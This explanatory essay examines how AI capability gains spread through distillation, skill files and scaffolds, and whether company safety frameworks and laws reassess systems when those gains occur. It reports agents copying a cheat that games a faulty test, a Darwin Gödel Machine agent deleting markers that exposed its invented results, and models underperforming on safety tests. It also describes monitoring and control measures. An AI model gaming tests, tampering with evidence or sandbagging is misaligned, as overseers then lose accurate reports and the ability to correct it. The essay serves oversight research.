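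The public evidence does not yet support calling distillation "the main reason". Settling the question would require training the same base model with and without the distilled answers, which only the companies concerned could easily do. It is easier to believe that distillation saves time and money, since companies would probably not go to such trouble otherwise.

Distilled gains can also pass to later models built on the distilled one. If Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 contains skills distilled from Claude or GPT, some of them may now be in Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, and neither Cursor nor the original developer could easily tell which ones.

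### Cheating spreads too

Most of these transfer experiments measured whether a score rose, so a trick that fools the scoring program would count as a successful transfer. Unwanted behaviours can therefore spread through the same channels.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer it required. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the faulty test instead.

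When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's submitted code, labelled as accepted or rejected. With no change to the models' weights, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Withdrawing approval reduced copying but didn't stop it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still copied it. A cheat in the record shows that others have cheated and how to do it, and a "rejected" label doesn't hide the method.

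Agents carried the habit of cheating to new work only while they remained in the same conversation. When they moved on to a second problem in that conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents that attempted the second one followed the rule.

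The habit spread quickly but didn't last. It would last if a developer turned the record into a stored memory, or trained the next model on the accepted work. An evolver or a training program would treat a record of loosened tests marked "accepted" as success.

Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a single warning in the team's chat, and to two after a second warning. A warning was much less effective if the cheat had already been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents still cheated in that case. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

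The rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because cheating was the only way to pass and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. All the tasks were programming problems, and most of the commercial models came from OpenAI. The comparisons between agents that saw a cheat and agents that didn't are more reliable than the rates, because Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

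### A few leading laboratories, or many?

Whether self-improvement concentrates capability in a few companies depends partly on where AI systems store their gains. Weights and unpublished training methods favour the leading companies, which can keep them secret and have the chips to use them. Other organisations benefit more when the gains are in skill files and scaffolds, which take few resources to make and copy.

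The argument for concentration is that the leaders' advantages feed one another. A company with the best model can use it to write better training code, keep that code private, and train a still better model. Outsiders may get little from the code even if it leaks. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is worth most to a company with enormous training runs, and some methods, as in Davidson's example, work better the more computing power they get. A leader can also stay ahead by improving faster than others copy, much as Zander and Kogut found that innovators delayed imitation by continuing to develop their products. If the leader gains g points a month and copying takes L months, the follower remains behind by:

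gap = g × L

If the leader gains two points a month and others take six months to copy its gains, the gap is 12 points. If self-improvement raises the leader's pace to five points a month, the gap grows to 30 points, even though copying still takes six months.

Supporters of the opposite view can argue that AI also speeds up copying. The entire search that produced one of the SelfSearch agents cost $4.03. Running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, that agent solved 82.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, tying OpenAI's Codex for the best score in a public comparison of scaffolds using the same model. Companies may not need to copy at all, since different models can draw much the same lesson from similar records. Distillation transfers part of what is in one model's weights to another model, and anyone with suitable hardware can build on an open-weight model once it is released.

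The gains that spread most easily, those stored in shared files and scaffolds, currently seem to matter least. On new tasks, they mostly added about five points or less, while Opus and Qwen3-235B started 36 points apart on one benchmark in the study by Lin, Wu and colleagues. Even in CoEvoSkills, where shared files greatly improved both models' scores, Opus led Mistral Large 3 by 26 points without the files and by 28 points with them.

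The long-term balance therefore depends mainly on how quickly gains spread beyond the leaders' weights, which the leaders can partly control. A laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use prevents competitors from distilling it, but gives up the revenue that would pay for the next model. If such a model became valuable enough for the laboratory's own research, keeping it private might be worth the lost sales, and competitors would lose the easiest way to acquire unreadable gains.

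## Do safety rules watch the places where gains are stored?

A safety assessment describes an AI system on a particular date. If the coding agent rewrites its skill files and tools the following week, the assessment may no longer hold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that AI companies mostly reassess after training events, such as a finished post-training run, and so overlook gains that an agent stores in its scaffold between assessments. That was a fair description of some rules in 2024. The rules of late 2026 also call for reassessment on a schedule, at releases and after measured jumps in capability, but hardly any require it when only the software around a model has changed.

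### What makes a company test again

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an Anthropic rule that called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic adopted that rule in October 2024 and has since dropped it. It now appears only in the list of past changes at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July.

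Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research always count. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

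None of this depends on a training run, so the claim no longer fits Anthropic. However, every trigger concerns a *model*. If Anthropic gave a released model a much better scaffold, it would not be releasing a new model, and it is unclear under the policy whether it would have to publish a new analysis. A scaffold rewritten just after the cut-off date for a scheduled report could also go unreported for seven months, because the cut-off can be 30 days before publication and the next report may come six months later.

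More frequent testing can lead to rushed work. Anthropic extended its first policy's three-month testing interval to six months for this reason. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and picking the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents added this technique to their own scaffolds, so a test without it can measure a weaker system than an agent might build.

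One of Anthropic's thresholds ignores location altogether. The policy recommends much stronger safeguards once AI either could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or has doubled the rate of AI progress. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by g, doubling the rate means:

progress in one year = g²

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so g is 9 and the threshold is 81. Better training code counts towards this figure whether people or agents wrote it. But in July Anthropic clarified that the overall pace of progress has to double. If agents took over much of the work of improving training code while other sources of progress slowed, the pace might stay the same, and Anthropic would then not consider this part of the threshold crossed.

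OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to covering scaffolds. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold for which OpenAI has no safeguards report. Examples include a significant new feature for an existing model, a small update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable by a large margin, and an agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. OpenAI also has to test with the best scaffolds available. Because scaffolds keep improving, it treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

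Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge the provision on agentic systems but object that OpenAI decides when to apply it. This is a fair objection, because a coding agent might make a hundred small edits to its skill files, none of them substantial, and nobody would ask the company's Safety Advisory Group for a ruling. An unexpected jump in capability also leads to a new assessment only if somebody has measured it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

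Google DeepMind's framework fits the original claim best. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote the April 2026 version, under which the company tests models with "appropriate scaffolding" to anticipate the systems people will probably build with them. A completed post-training run triggers an assessment. Allowing for future scaffolds is sensible, but the company has to guess how much an agent will improve its own scaffold before the next run.

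### What the laws count

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that company frameworks like these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws add a trigger based on the amount of computation used in training, which the companies have mostly moved away from.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers of models that pose such a risk have the heaviest duties. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and this code addresses scaffolds more directly than any of the other rules. Signatories undertake to update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training, access to additional tools, or more computing power during use.

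In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets the EU code and California's law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to revising its reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk. It also reviews the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

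The European Commission's guidelines take a narrower view of companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A common estimate of training computation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a company starts from a model that has 30 billion weights and took 10²⁵ operations to train, and updates it with a billion tokens from its agents' work. The update takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. At one such update every five hours, the company would need more than ten years to reach a third of the original total. Edits to prompts and scaffold involve no training, so they never count. Counting training operations is a reasonable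 way to spare a company that writes a few skill files from the duties of a model developer, but it doesn't measure how capable the company's agents have become.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial.

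The California law also covers companies' internal use of their own models. A large developer must assess the risk of catastrophe from that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and normally has to send the state a summary every three months. A summary is less than a new round of tests, but the company must send one even if it has trained and released nothing since the last. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Both states also require companies to report serious safety incidents, regardless of where the gain behind an incident is stored, though the harm may already have happened by then.

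### Ninety days without training

Several proposals from late 2026 would give overseers more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

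*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

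To see what these rules and proposals would cover, suppose a developer stops all training for 90 days while its agents keep working with frozen weights. The agents revise their prompts, their scaffold, and the code for the next training run.

| Rule or proposal | Main triggers | What happens during the 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Calendar, release, a judgement that risk has risen | A scheduled report may fall due. An extra analysis follows only if Anthropic decides that an internal model has become much riskier |
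| OpenAI's framework | Release, new agentic system, changed conditions, unexpected jump | OpenAI has to assess the revised agents if it judges the improvement substantial |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Completed post-training run | Probably nothing, because no run is completed |
| EU code of practice | Calendar, material change in capabilities | The developer has to update its report if new tools materially change what a released model can do |
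| California's law | Release, calendar, incident | The developer normally sends one summary of the risks of internal use |
| Amodei's wait | A much stronger model is ready to help with research | The new model stays out of the research, but agents running on an older one could continue |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Nothing, unless the developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Continuous presence of evaluators, speed of progress | Evaluators could examine the edits as the agents make them |

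So most of the rules could lead somebody to examine the revised agents, but few guarantee it. The gap is widest for training code, because it makes no model more capable until training resumes. Suppose the agents cut the computation needed for a given result by 1% a day. After 90 days the developer would need this share of the original amount:

0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The first run after the pause would then achieve about two and a half times as much with the same chips. At 1% a *week*, the saving would be only about 12%. Judging by AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, even the slower rate is optimistic, though that cut was one result from an earlier system.

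How much the agents can achieve also depends on what counts as training. They don't need to train a full model to measure whether a program runs faster, but they usually need small training runs to find out whether a new method makes models more capable. A pause that allowed small runs would let agents keep improving their methods, but one that banned these runs would also stop much safety research.

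OpenAI faced this choice in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking skills. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. As of 18 August, the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that OpenAI could study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

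OpenAI's measures also went beyond training. Right after the incident, it stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before it resumed. An agent needs to run code to revise and test its scaffold, so this restriction would also slow gains outside the weights. But OpenAI was trying to contain the models, not to track where their improvements were stored.

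Amodei's wait could cover more of the scenario if it applied to the research as well as to the new model. For example, the developer could freeze the training code at the start of the wait, or have outsiders examine every change to it before the next run. A freeze would be simple to check but would delay harmless repairs.

### What could an overseer record?

To follow gains wherever they are stored, an overseer would first need a complete list of the system's parts. For the coding agent, each entry would identify the checkpoint, the instructions, the stored memories and skill files, and the version of the scaffold. It would also cover the evolver, the scoring program and any outside software the agent relies on, such as the public test library. Every change would get a new entry, as in a version-control program, along with its test results. The developer could then rebuild the system as it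 was on any date.

Parts of this already exist. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point to Inspect, an open framework for testing AI systems from the UK AI Security Institute. In Inspect, researchers specify an agent's steps, tools and software environment in files that they can version and compare. But Inspect's standard agent can also write and run its own programs during a test, and the framework doesn't record whether these extended what the agent could do. An overseer would therefore have to list the parts again after a session and check which ones the agent keeps.

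Anthropic plans broader monitoring, which it calls "eyes on everything". It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data that conflicts with the document setting out Claude's intended character. These logs would cover training code, which most of the rules barely address.

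Records are most useful in combination with tests of the whole system. Suppose the developer tests the coding agent after every 64 edits and finds that it has begun to loosen tests. With all the versions saved, the developer can test the one halfway through, then halve the remaining range again, and so on. The number of further tests is:

log₂ 64 = 6

This search finds the edit after which the fault first appeared, provided the fault then persists and the tests detect it reliably. If two edits that are harmless on their own caused the fault together, the search finds the later one. When gains are stored in the weights, the search is coarser, because the developer can find the training round that introduced the fault but not what in that round caused it.

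The system also must not be able to edit the evidence. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent did this when it removed the markers that exposed invented results. It would be safer to keep the scoring program, the logs and the permissions out of an agent's reach.

Fixed tests have a drawback, however, because an agent that keeps improving against them will eventually fit their peculiarities. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues draw on a theoretical limit for the gap between an agent's score on N tests and its performance on new ones, which is roughly proportional to:

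√(d / N)

Here d measures how flexible the agent is in fitting the tests. Quadrupling the number of tests halves the limit. The paper concludes that a system needs a growing set of tests to keep improving, but an agent that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass. Someone else therefore has to supply new ones indefinitely.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In high-risk work, it now runs detectors on its models' internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays".

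Complete logs create a risk because they gather a company's training methods in one place, where a thief could copy them all. They may also contain users' private data. Anthropic already limits who can see its most sensitive material. It used to share the full text of its Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July it has only been required to share it with at least 200 employees.

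### Is it enough to measure capability?

A sceptic could reply that this record-keeping tracks the wrong thing, because a system that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether the skill is in its weights or in a text file. On this view, an overseer should test the complete system often and act when it crosses a threshold.

Much of this is right. Records alone don't show that a system is dangerous, and an overseer who can fund only records or tests should fund the tests. The major companies already largely work this way. In September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking abilities, based on evaluations of what the model could do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the designation means that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

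That last condition points to a measurement problem, because the designation applies to the model but the ability also depends on the tools. The result can change when somebody builds better tools. A test measures the ability of one combination of weights, prompts and scaffold, and the tester has to know which one.

An overseer can also learn from measurement when to act, but not what to remove. Suppose the coding agent crosses a threshold for finding security flaws a week after its developer installed a new checkpoint. The developer withdraws the checkpoint, but most of the gain came from a skill file that works almost as well with the old checkpoint. The developer could have found this by testing every combination of the old and new versions of each part, but only if it had kept those versions. It would also need to know who else has a copy of the skill file.

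Thresholds can also be hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It has since revised the threshold's definition twice. A model may also deliberately perform worse in a safety test than in real use, a problem OpenAI lists among its research priorities. A record of what changed gives an overseer some evidence that doesn't depend on how the model performs in tests.

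### What outside reviewers can confirm

Most of these rules let the company decide the key questions, including whether a change is substantial or a risk is significantly greater. How far outsiders can trust those judgements depends on what they can check. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research *and* the report's public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a full review at other times.

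On 20 October 2026, the evaluation group METR published the most informative review so far. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

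This matters more for a self-improving system than for a fixed one. If a system is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, every capability gain weakens the case for its safety, wherever the system stores the gain. The case then depends more on safeguards, which METR found less convincing. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

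METR's review also appeared about three months after the date it concerned, a delay almost as long as the 90 days in the scenario. Anthropic's standard procedure gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment. A company that released a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, could release 144 in that time. A review can still be valuable if it examines the process that approves changes, because that process changes less often than the system.

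That requires access to a company's working records. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors in that position could ask to see the history of a skill file or a training program as well as the latest test scores.
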